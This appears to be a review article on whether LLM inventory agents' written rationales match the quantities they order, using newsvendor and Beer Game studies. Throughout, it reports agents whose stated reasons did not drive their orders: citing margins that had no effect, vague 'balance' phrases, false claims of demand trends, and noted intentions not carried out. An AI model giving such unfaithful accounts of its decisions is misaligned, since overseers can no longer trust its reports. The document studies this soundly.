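# Do LLM Agents' Stated Reasons Match the Quantities They Order?

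## Ordering tasks, and what it means for a stated reason to match an order

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and generate text in reply. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to other software so that its output has effects, such as sending a message or placing an order. Researchers have tried using these agents to manage stock. Every week the agent gets a report on sales and inventory and replies with a number of units to buy. In many set-ups it must also write a rationale, a few sentences on why it chose that number.

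People may rely on rationales when deciding whether to accept an order. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, ran an inventory game with 69 participants, who earned more when they saw a model's suggested order and its written reasoning than when they saw only a standard formula's suggestion. The experiment does not separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the extra suggestion. A manager who reads "port delays, so I am ordering extra" will probably assume that the delays explain the large order and that the agent will order less once the port clears, but both assumptions can be wrong. Few studies have measured how well rationales match orders, and some of the most careful evidence comes from card games and question answering, where the right answer is easier to compute.

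### What the agent sees and what it returns

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) puts a model in charge of restocking for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. The paper's sample report, for week 10, lists an empty shelf, 66 units at sea in three shipments, demand of 29 units where 20 is usual, a forecast of 28, the waiting time at the port, supplier scorecards and a cost breakdown. The agent can take a few side actions, such as flying in stock at a high price. It then ends the week with one software call that includes a rationale, a quantity from 0 to 100, a shipping route and a supplier. The simulation does not advance without the rationale, so a full run produces a written reason for each of the 26 orders.

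Baek and colleagues use a slightly different format, in which the agent returns a quantity, a step-by-step rationale, a short summary for human readers and, optionally, a note to itself. The model keeps no conversation history between periods, so the agent can carry forward a discovery such as "deliveries take three periods, not one" only by writing it in the note.

Deb and Krishnan instruct their agents to put all reasoning in the rationale so that "your thinking is always visible". A rationale cannot guarantee this, and they treat it as a lower bound on what the model knows, since a model may keep track of something it never mentions. Many recent models also generate hidden reasoning, text that comes before the answer and that the developer keeps apart from it or does not show. An agent can settle on a quantity there and write the rationale afterwards. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026),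 a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, also warns that asking for an explanation can influence the decision, so an agent that must explain its orders may order differently than it would if it did not have to explain them.

### The newsvendor problem

The simplest ordering task has a single selling period. A newspaper seller buys copies in the morning, before knowing how many customers will come, and cannot restock during the day. Unsold copies are worthless by evening. Fashion retailers and restaurants ordering promotional toys face a similar problem.

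Suppose each copy costs c and sells for p, and the vendor has already decided to buy q copies. Should there be one more? The extra copy costs c whatever happens, and it brings in p only if demand turns out to be greater than q. Write F(q) for the probability that demand is q or less. The extra copy then sells with probability 1 − F(q), and its expected contribution to profit is p(1 − F(q)) − c. For small q this is positive, because the copy will almost certainly sell. It shrinks as q grows, and expected profit is highest at the quantity where it reaches zero, that is, where p(1 − F(q)) = c. Rearranging gives the optimal quantity:

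F(q*) = (p − c)/p

The ratio on the right, called the critical fractile, is the probability of meeting all demand that maximizes expected profit. If the vendor can sell leftovers at a salvage price s, the denominator becomes p − s.

The standard numbers come from an experiment on business students by Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*. A fictional product called a wodget sells for 12 francs, and demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. When a wodget costs 3 francs, the critical fractile is (12 − 3)/12, or 0.75, and the best order is 75% of the way up the range, at 225. When it costs 9 francs, the fractile is 0.25 and the best order is 75. (Strictly there is a tie. The 226th wodget in the cheap case sells one time in four and so earns back exactly the 3 francs it costs.)

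The most profitable order can feel wrong because it often leaves stock unsold. At a cost of 3 francs, the best order is 225 wodgets, which leaves some unsold on about three days in four. It earns 1,017 francs on average, while an order of 150, in the middle of the range, earns 903. At a cost of 9 francs, an error of the same size removes almost all the profit, since 75 wodgets earn 114 francs on average and 150 earn 3. The students in Schweitzer and Cachon's experiment ordered too few of the high-margin product and too many of the low-margin one, and LLMs have since done the same.

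Experimenters usually repeat the task over many rounds. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) gave models 15 rounds with the wodget prices. Each round, it asked for an order and the reasoning behind it, then reported the actual demand and profit. Only this information carries over from one round to the next. Since the agent already knows the probability of every level of demand, the latest figure gives it no reason to change its order. An agent that writes "demand was 210 last time, so I will go up from 185" is reasoning badly, but it may be accurately reporting why it changed its order.

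### Replenishment with delivery delays

Most real stock keeps for longer than a day and takes time to arrive. In the version of the task that Baek and colleagues use, each period follows a fixed sequence. The agent looks at its stock and at past demand, then places an order. Shipments from earlier orders arrive, customers buy what they can, and the remaining stock carries over at a holding cost. Unmet demand is lost. Deliveries may be immediate, take four periods or vary at random, and in the random setting a quarter of all orders never arrive.

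As in the newsvendor problem, the agent must weigh the profit lost by being one unit short against the cost of storing one extra unit for a period. With a profit margin of p per unit and a holding cost of h per unit per period, the critical fractile is p/(p + h). In Deb and Krishnan's importing business, a missed sale costs $20 and storing a unit for a week costs $1, so the fractile is 20/21, or about 95%, and the agent should very rarely run out.

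When deliveries are delayed, a retailer also has to track the supply line, the units ordered but not yet received, which the newsvendor does not have to think about. In an example from *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015), a retailer who wants 1,000 widgets a week from a supplier six weeks away needs 6,000 on order at all times. Forgetting the units already on order is expensive. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) compares this mistake to a diner who is still hungry because the first meal has not come, and who orders another each time the waiter passes.

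A base-stock rule deals with this by setting a fixed target for the firm's stock on hand plus its supply line (units ordered but not yet received), minus any backlog (units owed to waiting customers). Each week the firm orders enough to bring that total up to the target.

Deb and Krishnan use such a rule as a baseline. In their setup, demand averages 20 units a week with a standard deviation of 4. An order has to cover four weeks, three for the voyage and one until the next chance to order, so expected demand over that time is 80. The safety margin is 1.67 × 4 × √4, or about 13 units. A margin of 1.67 standard deviations keeps the chance of running out to 1 in 21. The target is therefore about 93. The week-10 report lists nothing on the shelf and 66 units at sea, so the rule gives an order of 93 − 66 = 27. A manager who looked only at the empty shelf would order 93, and would place a similar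 order the next week. If customers waited for late goods instead of leaving, and the firm owed them 5 units, the order would be 32.

With lost sales, as in both of these simulations, a base-stock policy is a good rule of thumb. Baek and colleagues, who use a version with an upper limit on each order, say that finding the optimal policy is hard even for a single product.

### The Beer Game

The Beer Game puts four such firms in a row. Customers buy beer from a retailer, who orders from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Teachers at MIT developed it as a board game for management students, and Sterman's 1987 paper sets out the classic rules.

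Each player runs one firm and decides each week how many cases to order from the next firm up or, at the factory, how many to brew. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week. Customers wait for unfilled orders, and each case owed to them costs $1.00 a week until it is supplied. The team tries to keep the total cost of all four firms low. Every firm starts with 12 cases in stock, and four cases a week flow down the chain. In week 5, customer demand rises without warning to eight cases a week and stays there.

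Each player knows little beyond their own firm's records. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. The others see the orders of the firm directly below them, a week late. The players may not confer. The retailer receives beer three weeks after ordering it if the wholesaler has it in stock, and later if the wholesaler has to wait for the distributor.

This makes stated reasons harder to judge in the Beer Game than in the newsvendor problem. A distributor who writes "demand is rising" may be right about the orders coming in and wrong about how much beer people are drinking, because another player decides those orders. Part of the rise may be a delayed reaction to the distributor's own late deliveries.

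Researchers have replaced the human players with models in different ways. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) fills all four positions with LLM agents. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) has a 25-week version in which customer demand jumps from 100 to 400 units and the firms the model does not control follow fixed equations, which makes it easier to trace an outcome to the one agent under test. Long and colleagues stress that an agent facing the same situation can order different amounts on different runs. An agent's policy, the rule that links what it observes to what it orders, therefore has to include chance, and one order with its rationale is a single draw from that policy.

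### Four meanings of "match"

An agent might manage stock for an importer. This week's report lists 10 units on the shelf, 60 on order, no backlog, sales of 30 last week and ships waiting 15 days to unload. The agent writes: "The port is congested, so I am raising my target from 90 to 100 units. I have 10 on hand and 60 on order, so I will order 30." It then submits an order for 30. Whether the reason matches the order depends on which of four meanings of "match" we use.

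**Execution consistency** means that the quantity submitted equals the quantity the agent said it would order. The agent wrote 30 and submitted 30, so it passed. It would have failed if it had submitted 20, however good its reasoning. Software can check this in every round if the agent states its intended number in a machine-readable form.

**Derivation validity** means that the stated quantity follows from the inputs and rule the agent stated. A target of 100, less 10 on hand and 60 on order, leaves 30, so the agent passes again. If it had written "so I will order 20" and then submitted 20, the order would have passed on execution and failed on derivation. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separates execution from derivation in poker and finds that agents are far more reliable at one than at the other. Derivation validity does not require the stated inputs to be true.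 An agent that misread the report and wrote "50 on order" could still subtract correctly and get 40.

**Causal faithfulness** means that the factors named in the rationale are the ones that determined the order. Reading the rationale can't establish this, because it depends on what the agent would have done in a different week. Suppose a researcher gives the agent the same report, except that the port is clear. If the rationale is true, the target should fall back to 90 and the order to 20. The researcher runs the altered week twenty times, to allow for chance, and the agent still orders about 30. Then the researcher restores the congestion and changes last week's sales from 30 to 18. Now the agent orders about 18. Although the rationale's arithmetic was correct, the agent seems to be reordering whatever it sold the week before, regardless of the port.

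*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that a single run of such a test proves little, because the same model can respond differently each time, and that models react to wording changes that should not matter. Editing the port figures must therefore change the order more than an irrelevant edit does before the change counts as evidence that those figures affected the order.

**Predictive value** is how much a rationale improves forecasts of the agent's orders in other situations. To measure it, a researcher asks people or another model to forecast the agent's orders in new weeks, some with the rationale and some without, and compares their errors. The group without the rationale is needed because a forecaster can often guess an order from the stock report alone. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures explanations against such a baseline for this reason.

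How the invented rationale would do on this last test depends on which weeks the researcher picks. A forecaster who believes it will expect larger orders when the port is congested. In some of Deb and Krishnan's simulated histories, port congestion overlaps with a rise in demand. An agent that reorders last week's sales would then buy more during congestion, so the rationale would improve the forecast even though it names the wrong cause. In a business where the port is congested when demand is low, the same rationale would mislead the forecaster. A true reason can also fail to improve a forecast, as when an agent says "I am topping up to 90" and everyone already knows that it tops its stock up to 90 each week.

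A stated reason can be causally faithful even if the agent doesn't order the quantity it stated. For example, an agent may actually be responding to port delays when it writes that it will order 30 because of them, but then submit 25.

The published terms are less clearly separated than these four, so two papers that report on "faithfulness" may have measured different things. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines faithfulness as consistency with the model's decision process and uses "simulatability" for how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. It also describes a view on which simulatability is a special case of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures faithfulness by success at prediction.

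### A matching order can be a bad order

None of the four questions is about whether the order was good. For the wodget that costs 9 francs, the best order is 75. An agent might write, "Running out is worse than having leftovers, so I want to cover demand three times out of four. That means 225," and then submit 225. The arithmetic and execution are right, and the stated aim may well have driven the decision, but the order loses 333 francs on average.

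Liu and colleagues report a similar real case. A small model, LLaMA-8B, used a critical fractile of 0.25 for a high-margin product, when the correct value was 0.75. It then multiplied average demand by the fractile it had used and got 150.5 × 0.25 = 37.625. Both the ratio and the method are wrong, since the fractile marks a point in the range of demand, not a fraction of the average. But the number follows from the model's stated steps.

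Agents also sometimes order the optimal quantity without using the reason they state. Suppose that an agent orders 225 when the wodget costs 3 francs and explains that it calculated a critical fractile of 0.75. The order is optimal and the reason is a textbook one. Then the cost rises to 9 francs, and the agent orders 225 again. The fractile has fallen to 0.25, which calls for a smaller order, so the first order did not come from the fractile either. Detecting this required a second order, made under conditions where the stated reason called for a different quantity.

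Profit in a given round is an even worse guide. When each unit costs 3 francs, the best order is 225, but that order loses 195 francs if only 40 customers come. Schweitzer and Cachon note that the best order in advance is rarely the best in hindsight.

Keeping the questions separate is useful because execution and derivation can be checked without a benchmark for the best order. Such a benchmark is hard to get in the Beer Game, where Sterman found the optimum intractable and used one from simulation instead. Wang makes this point about the poker study, where comparing an agent's decision with its own stated rule is valid even if the experimenter's idea of correct play is flawed.

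### Reasons too vague to be wrong

All of this assumes that the rationale contains something to check, but often it contains very little. In one round that Liu and colleagues describe, GPT-4o had just seen high demand and ordered 230 units of a product for which the optimum was 75. An order of that size loses about 363 francs on average. GPT-4o wrote that its aim was to "balance profit maximization with inventory risk minimization", which would have suited an order of 75 or 150 just as well.

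The correct formula itself balances shortage against surplus. At a cost of 3 francs, a leftover wodget loses 3 francs and a missed sale loses 9. An order of 225 results in leftovers with probability 0.75 and a shortage with probability 0.25, and 0.75 × 3 equals 0.25 × 9. At a cost of 9 francs, the two losses are swapped and the correct order is 75. An agent that orders the right amount in either case is therefore balancing shortage against surplus, but an agent that orders the wrong amount can describe itself in the same words, because the phrase leaves out the weights that determine the order.

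This rationale is hard to evaluate with the four checks. Execution consistency cannot be tested because there is no stated quantity to compare with the order, and there is no derivation to verify because the rationale gives no rule or inputs. Causal faithfulness is barely testable. An agent that balances the two risks might be expected to order less when the unit cost rises, but the rationale does not imply any particular reduction. It also adds little predictive value, since a forecaster who knows the task already knows that there is a trade-off. In this experiment the phrase may be little more than an echo of Liu and colleagues' prompt, which asks the model to "weigh the trade-off between overordering (leftover) and underordering (shortage)". They also found that GPT-4o kept using phrases about balancing the two risks when the product changed from high margin to low margin or the reverse,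 although the best order had moved by 150 units.

A stated reason is vaguer the fewer orders it rules out. "I am balancing the risks" rules out perhaps 1 and 300. "The margin is high, so I am ordering more than average demand" rules out everything up to 150. "Demand was above my last order of 185, so I am going higher" rules out 185 and below, so a reader can check the direction of the change even though the reason gives no figure for the new order. "I want enough stock to meet demand three times out of four" rules out everything except 225 and the quantities right next to it.

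If a study scores agents over many rounds by counting only the contradictions between their reasons and their orders, an agent that always writes about balance will have none, and one that states a target each week will have a few. The count is meaningful only alongside the share of rationales that were specific enough to contradict an order.

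## Stated reasons read beside orders in newsvendor experiments

Anyone can calculate the best order in the newsvendor problem, which makes it convenient for comparing stated reasons with orders. Liu and colleagues made this comparison in December 2025 with GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B, which were already old then and are several generations behind the models of late 2026.

Each model played the 15-round wodget game ten times in each condition, with different demand sequences, for a total of 150 orders and 150 reasons per model per condition. The prompt in the first experiment gave the price, the unit cost and the range of demand. The second experiment added the critical-fractile formula. The third kept the formula and raised demand to between 901 and 1,200 units, where any order in the range makes money. Liu and colleagues also tried a bell-shaped demand distribution and a skewed one in place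 of the flat one. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to 1.0, so the same prompt could produce different orders.

### Orders that barely respond to the margin

The table gives average orders under uniform demand from 1 to 300, with no formula provided. The student figures come from Schweitzer and Cachon's experiment, as reported by Liu and colleagues. The expected profits, in francs per round, are calculated from the average orders.

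| | Order at high margin | Expected profit | Order at low margin | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 1,017 | 75 | 114 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 979 | 175 | −84 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 968 | 169 | −61 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 897 | 158 | −22 |
| Students | 177 | 970 | 134 | 46 |

An order of q leaves q(q − 1)/600 wodgets unsold on average, so expected sales are q minus that amount. Multiplying expected sales by the price of 12 francs and subtracting the cost of the order, at c francs per wodget, gives an expected profit of (12 − c)q − q(q − 1)/50. If an agent's orders vary from round to round, using its average order for q slightly overstates expected profit, by the variance of the orders divided by 50. With a standard deviation of 30 wodgets, the overstatement is 18 francs a round.

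The students and all three models in the table ordered too little of the high-margin product and too much of the low-margin one. Researchers call this the pull-to-center effect because both errors move orders toward average demand, which is about 150. The term fits the students better than the models, because the models all ordered more than 150 of the low-margin product, overshooting the average.

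The gap between the two order columns matters more for judging the stated reasons. When the unit cost rises from 3 francs to 9, the best order falls by 150 units. The students cut their average order by 43 units, GPT-4 and GPT-4o cut theirs by 7, and LLaMA-8B raised its average by 11. So if GPT-4 wrote that it chose a quantity because the margin was high, a reader would have reason to doubt it, although the margin could still have affected its orders in some rounds without showing in the average.

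With the other demand distributions, GPT-4 ordered about 180 in all four conditions, which was close to the best order in only one of them. When demand was bell-shaped and the margin was high, its average order was 181 and the best order was 184, so that result alone could easily be mistaken for excellent judgment. At the low margin, it ordered 176, and the best order was 117.

Liu and colleagues summarize the pull toward average demand in a score. The formula they print divides the distance from average demand to the best order by the distance from average demand to the actual order. For GPT-4 at the high margin that would be 75/32, or about 2.3, but the scores they report are 0.41 and 0.45. These fit the same fraction turned upside down, which is also how Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, a set of inventory tests for LLM agents, define the adjustment:

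score = (q − μ)/(q* − μ)

Here μ is average demand and q* is the best order. A score of 1 means the agent ordered q*, 0 means it ordered μ, and a negative score means it moved from μ in the direction away from q*.

Read this way, the scores undercut one of the paper's headline claims, that GPT-4 amplifies the human bias by 70%. Liu and colleagues base this on the low-margin product, where GPT-4 exceeded the best order by 100 units and the students exceeded it by 59. But they also report scores separately by which product came first. For students who began with the high-margin product, the scores convert back to orders of 177 at the high margin and 134 at the low margin, exactly the benchmark in the table. For students who began with the low-margin product, they convert to about 168 and 170. GPT-4's low-margin order in that second sequence was about 172, so the amplification seems to exist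 only in comparison with the first group of students.

The product sequence also affected GPT-4o's orders. Its low-margin order was about 178 units when the high-margin product came first and about 158 when it came second. This difference of about 20 units is three times the effect of the margin, though part of it may be chance because there were so few repetitions. None of the stock phrases that Liu and colleagues quote from GPT-4o refers to the earlier product.

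### What the gap costs

A manager looking only at profits would not have noticed the high-margin error, even if an agent calculated 225 and ordered 182 for months. GPT-4's average order of 182 lowers expected profit by 38 francs a round, from 1,017, or about 4%. Demand varies so much that profit from a single round at that order has a standard deviation of about 720 francs. The standard error is nearly 190 francs for the average of 15 rounds and about 60 for the average of 150, both larger than the 38-franc loss.

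At the low margin, ordering 175 instead of 75 turns an expected profit of 114 francs into an expected loss of 84. Even that loss could be mistaken for bad luck over 15 rounds, but it would be hard to miss over 150.

The penalty for a given error is almost the same for both products, roughly the square of the error divided by 50. The products differ in the size of the error and in how much profit they earn. Checking profit is therefore most likely to reveal a mismatch where margins are low. A business with high margins would have to compare the written reasoning with the order directly.

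### Calculating the best order and then changing it

Some models correctly worked out the best quantity in their reasoning and then ordered something else. Liu and colleagues do not say how often this happened. In their clearest example, from the experiment with the formula, GPT-4 wrote that the formula pointed to 225 and continued, "I adjust to 210 to mitigate surplus risk".

Liu and colleagues present this example as a low-margin case, for which the formula gives 75, not 225. Either the quotation comes from a high-margin round and was misplaced, or GPT-4 used the wrong critical fractile before making any adjustment. In the first case, the change from 225 to 210 costs 5 francs out of 1,017. In the second, the order of 210 loses 248 francs on average, and the adjustment moves it only slightly closer to 75.

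GPT-4 probably passes on execution consistency, since it announced 210, though the paper does not print the submitted order beside the sentence. It fails on derivation validity. The formula gives 225 if the product was the high-margin one, but surplus risk, the reason for ordering less, would have justified 220 or 180 as well as 210. The sentence may still be causally faithful, because GPT-4 states that it is departing from the formula and gives a motive. A researcher could test that motive by letting the seller return unsold wodgets for part of their cost and checking whether the deduction shrinks. The sentence also has some predictive value, since a reader could use it to forecast orders slightly below the formula's quantity.

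It would be misleading, then, to say this agent writes one thing and does another. Calculating 225 and ordering 210 without comment would be more troubling. The paper's description covers both cases without distinguishing them. Agents also hedge against their own stated rules in poker, where researchers can check each step.

Every prompt included the formula, but GPT-4's orders did not stay close to the quantity the formula gives. For the low-margin product with flat demand, the gap between the model's order and the best order grew by about 1.2 units per round, or about 17 units over a full game.

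GPT-4o behaved quite differently once it had the formula, and its reasons and orders then matched more closely than any others in the study. Its reasons in the third experiment referred to the target fractile and the demand distribution. It ordered 1,126 on average where the optimal order was 1,125, and 976 where it was 975. When the margin changed, the order moved by 150 units, as the stated rule requires. This is some evidence of causal faithfulness, because the experimenters varied a factor GPT-4o had named and the order changed with it. The abstract's claim that GPT-4o "performed near-optimally" needs the same qualification, though, since with flat demand and no formula it ordered 176 and 169.

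LLaMA-8B is harder to classify. Liu and colleagues quote it as "ordering around the demand mean of 150", which fits its average orders of 148 and 158 without the formula. This is a more informative account of a policy than anything they quote from GPT-4, though the policy is poor. The description does not hold in the third experiment, where average demand was about 1,050 and LLaMA-8B ordered 1,002 and 1,001. The paper also presents LLaMA-8B's faulty calculation of 37.625 among the results for demand between 901 and 1,200, but the calculation uses an average of 150.5, which belongs to the range from 1 to 300.

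### Worrying about the wrong cost

GPT-4o gave "balance" as its reason for ordering 230 units, and the same justification recurred across the models. The stated reasons are more interesting where they include a concern about one side of that balance.

They stressed the danger of leftovers for the high-margin product and the risk of missed sales for the low-margin one. The costs justify the opposite emphasis, because a missed sale costs more than a leftover wodget at the high margin and less at the low margin.

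These reasons loosely match the orders. A seller preoccupied with leftovers orders too little, one preoccupied with lost sales orders too much, and the models made both errors. The rationales may faithfully report a mistaken motive, or the models may have chosen about the same quantity for both products and then cited whichever concern would justify it. The averages slightly favor the second interpretation for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If fear of lost sales drove the low-margin orders and fear of leftovers drove the high-margin ones, we would expect the low-margin orders to be larger, but only LLaMA-8B ordered that way. This remains a suspicion because the paper does not break the reasons down by model and round.

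GPT-4 also justified changes to its order by pointing to "new trends" or "increased volatility" in demand. Both claims are false, since the distribution never changes. But the talk of trends describes fairly accurately what GPT-4 was doing, so it may well reflect the real reason for the changes. After the largest forecast errors with flat demand, GPT-4 moved its order toward the latest demand figure in 86% to 93% of rounds, depending on which product came first, compared with about 71% after the smallest errors. The students left their orders unchanged in roughly 60% to 70% of rounds.

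Baek and colleagues describe a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, writing something similar in a different task. Demand in the run averaged about 100 units a period, with a standard deviation of about 25. After a demand of 145, Gemini recorded a "demand regime shift" in its notes and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Demand over the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. Gemini's mistake is more understandable than GPT-4's, because Gemini was not given the distribution and had only a short demand history.

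### Talk of risk when every order makes money

In the third experiment, GPT-4 often wrote about "managing risk", which Liu and colleagues treat as a plain mistake. They call the setting risk-neutral and write that every unit would sell at a profit. This is not quite accurate, because the design guarantees a profit only on the order as a whole. At the high margin, the best order, 1,125 units, leaves some unsold on about three days in four.

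Larger orders also make daily profit less steady. At the low margin, an order of 901 always earns 2,703 francs, while an order of 1,200 earns anything from 12 to 3,600. A seller who preferred steady income would have a reason to order less, and "managing risk" would accurately describe that reason. The prompt asked for maximum profit, so GPT-4 may have been pursuing an aim that nobody gave it, but that would not make its stated reason false.

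The orders allow a rough test of the stated aversion to risk. Each unit beyond the most profitable quantity lowers expected profit and makes profit more variable, so a risk-averse agent would order less than that quantity of both products. GPT-4 ordered 1,112 of the high-margin product, which is 13 below the best order and fits the stated motive. It ordered 980 of the low-margin product, which is 5 above the best order and does not fit, though the discrepancy is small. The conflict is much larger in the first experiment, where risk aversion cannot explain an order of 175 low-margin wodgets when the best order is 75.

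Comparing the third experiment with the first also can't isolate the effect of removing the chance of a loss, because the third both adds the formula and raises demand. The proper comparison is with the second experiment, for which Liu and colleagues report trends over the rounds but no table of average orders.

### How often, and why

Liu and colleagues analyze the stated reasons qualitatively, looking at how the model represents the task, which shortcuts it uses, how it justifies its choice and how it takes in feedback. They also include a word cloud and a few quotations. They do not count the rounds in which the text and the order disagreed, so the study has no mismatch rate.

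The average orders can't be used to work out how often GPT-4's order differed from its calculation either. Its high-margin order in the third experiment was 13 units below the optimum on average. If each adjustment was 15 units, like the one from 225 to 210, GPT-4 must have adjusted in nearly nine rounds out of ten. If it sometimes abandoned the calculation and ordered average demand, 75 units lower, doing so in about one round in six would produce the same average. Someone would have to compare the quantity calculated in each of the 150 reasons with the order.

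Liu and colleagues attribute the differences between the models to architecture. They say that GPT-4 overthinks, that GPT-4o has a streamlined design that goes straight to the answer, and that the attention mechanism makes all three models overweight recent figures. These explanations are conjectures, because OpenAI has not published the designs of GPT-4 and GPT-4o in any detail. The three models also differ in training data, training methods and size, and the experiment does not vary any one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

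Later work gives the overthinking idea little support. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models, which generate hidden reasoning, with matched non-reasoning models on 30 tests of cognitive bias. The reasoning model was slightly more biased in all four model families, but the pooled difference was only 0.031, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074. The true difference could easily be zero, and though a small effect is possible, there is no sign of a large one. The tests were not ordering tasks, and GPT-4 is not a reasoning model in this sense.

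Imitation is a simpler possible explanation. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, tested LLMs on nine published experiments in operations management, including Schweitzer and Cachon's. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and several open models, but no dedicated reasoning models. The LLMs mostly reproduced the direction of the human effects, but their answers often had a different spread from people's. One would expect roughly this from systems trained on human writing, some of which discusses these biases. Liu and colleagues kept the original product name, price and costs, so their models' training data may have included the wodget problem. If so, a model could have learned both the textbook solution and the typical human error, which would help explain a correct calculation followed by a biased order. This too is a conjecture, which an experiment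 with an unfamiliar product and new numbers could test.

### A shortfall of 300 and an order of 210

One transcript from Baek and colleagues contains an apparent mismatch that they do not discuss. The product is a strap top from the clothing chain H&M, in the version of their inventory game with random delivery times and lost orders. In period 10, the standard formula recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as still on their way. Gemini 3 Flash was given that recommendation and could override it. Its response identified several old shipments that had never arrived, excluded them, and put the effective supply at 390 units and average demand at about 230 per period. It gave the result as "Shortfall ≈ 300 units" but ordered 210.

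Baek and colleagues present this as a success, and in one respect it is, because the formula would have left the shelf empty. They mention the 210 in the next sentence but do not explain why it is 90 less than the shortfall.

An order of 300 fits a target of three periods of demand in hand, because 3 × 230 − 390 = 300. The order of 210 is harder to explain. Gemini may have applied the upper limit on each order that the prompt describes, but the standard formula sets that limit at average demand over the whole history plus a safety margin, so it could be 210 only if 230 was a recent average and earlier demand was lower. The risk of lost orders doesn't explain 210 either, because an agent that needs 300 units and allows for losing one order in four should order about 400.

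The quotation also has gaps, marked by dots, and the missing text might contain the step from 300 to 210. So this is at most a possible failure of derivation validity. It is not clearly a failure of execution, because the quoted passage gives a shortfall but no intended order. It is also a single decision, which Baek and colleagues chose to illustrate something else. One pass through their benchmark involves about 64,000 orders, each with a rationale, so a systematic count would be feasible.

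A stated rule can also be impossible to follow, whatever the agent orders. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (January 2026) quotes GPT-4o advising a firm to reorder once stock falls to 89 units or fewer and to bring it back up to 80. The advice is fluent and uses the right terms. With 60 units in stock, the firm would order 20, but with 85 it would have to order minus 5, which is impossible.

### Newer models

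Newsvendor experiments that pair orders with stated reasons are hard to find for 2026 models. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues had five models play 20 newsvendor rounds and found that only GPT-4.1 and a Gemini 2.5 model overcame the usual ordering biases. They measured orders but did not compare them with written reasons.

Calculation is no longer much of an obstacle for LLMs. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) reports on models that can run code while devising an inventory policy. On all 26 test problems, gpt-5.6-sol came within 0.5% of the best benchmark method. Where researchers could compute the exact optimum, both gpt-5.6-sol and claude-fable-5 found it or came very close. Each query took 37 minutes on average, mostly computing time. An agent that has to choose a quantity every morning works under different conditions, and GPT-4 departed from the right rule even though it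 knew it.

The insensitivity to margins also appears in multi-period ordering. Baek and colleagues varied the critical fractile from 0.50 to 0.95 and recorded how often each method finished a period with stock left over, which should happen more often as the fractile rises. Under the standard formula, the share of such periods rose from 47.0% to 59.7%. It rose only from 73.6% to 76.4% when Gemini 3 Flash ordered alone, and from 54.4% to 58.1% when GPT-5 Mini did. The prompts supplied the profit margin and the holding cost, so an agent that gives them as reasons is citing figures that had little influence on how much it stocked.

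The closest evidence on the strongest recent models is in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), where agents did the buying for a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler over 90 days and kept a notebook. Among nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the researchers found 136 cases in which an agent wrote a numerical demand forecast for a product. In 107 of them (79%), the agent stocked less than 60% of its own forecast.

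Someone who sells perishable goods at a thin margin should often stock less than expected demand, as with the 9-franc wodget, but 60% is very low. With normally distributed demand and a critical fractile of 0.25, it would be the best choice only if the standard deviation of demand were about 60% of the average. Runs that bought less also earned less, both within every model and across models, which suggests that the caution was excessive. The larger weakness is that 136 is a tiny sample of the decisions these agents made. In 485 runs, each covering some 18 products for 90 days, the nine models made well over 700,000 daily stocking decisions, and fewer than one in 5,000 included a number to check.

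Bansal and colleagues also looked at notes in which a model called for more stock of a product that had often run out over the previous week, which is closer to a stated intention. GPT-6 Astra raised its orders in 3 of 26 such cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 5 of 24. After broccoli had been out of stock for seven straight days, GPT-6 Astra wrote that it would "test a modest increase in its forecast", and broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days. When the researchers replayed the restocking cases and placed the orders described in the notes, the value of the business at the end of the quarter rose by between 1.3% and 2.7% of sales.

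## Stated reasons compared with rules estimated from the orders

GPT-4's average orders show that it hardly responded to the profit margin, but they don't show what it did respond to. A researcher with a long enough record can estimate that from the orders. Each row of the record covers one week and lists the information the agent had (recent sales, stock on hand and the supply line) and the quantity it ordered. A linear regression then finds the weighted sum of those inputs that minimizes the squared errors in predicting the orders.

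A weight of −0.5 on stock means the agent orders half a unit less for each extra unit on the shelf, if sales and the supply line stay the same. A base-stock rule gives both stock and the supply line a weight of −1. An agent that looks only at the shelf gives the supply line a weight of zero. If that agent keeps citing the supply line in its stated reasons, either those reasons or the estimate is wrong.

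### Sterman's ordering rule

Sterman estimated a rule of this kind for human players of the Beer Game, in the study that *Management Science* published in 1989:

order = max(0, L + α(T − S − βP))

- L is the player's forecast of incoming orders. Each week the player updates it to θ times the latest incoming order plus (1 − θ) times the old forecast.
- S is the player's stock, minus any backlog.
- P is the supply line.
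- T is the target, which combines the stock the player wants with β times the supply line the player wants.
- α is the share of the gap between target and actual that the player tries to close in one week.
- β is the fraction of the supply line that the player takes into account. At 1, the player counts every case on order. At 0, the player forgets each order until it arrives.
- The maximum with zero is there because players cannot place negative orders.

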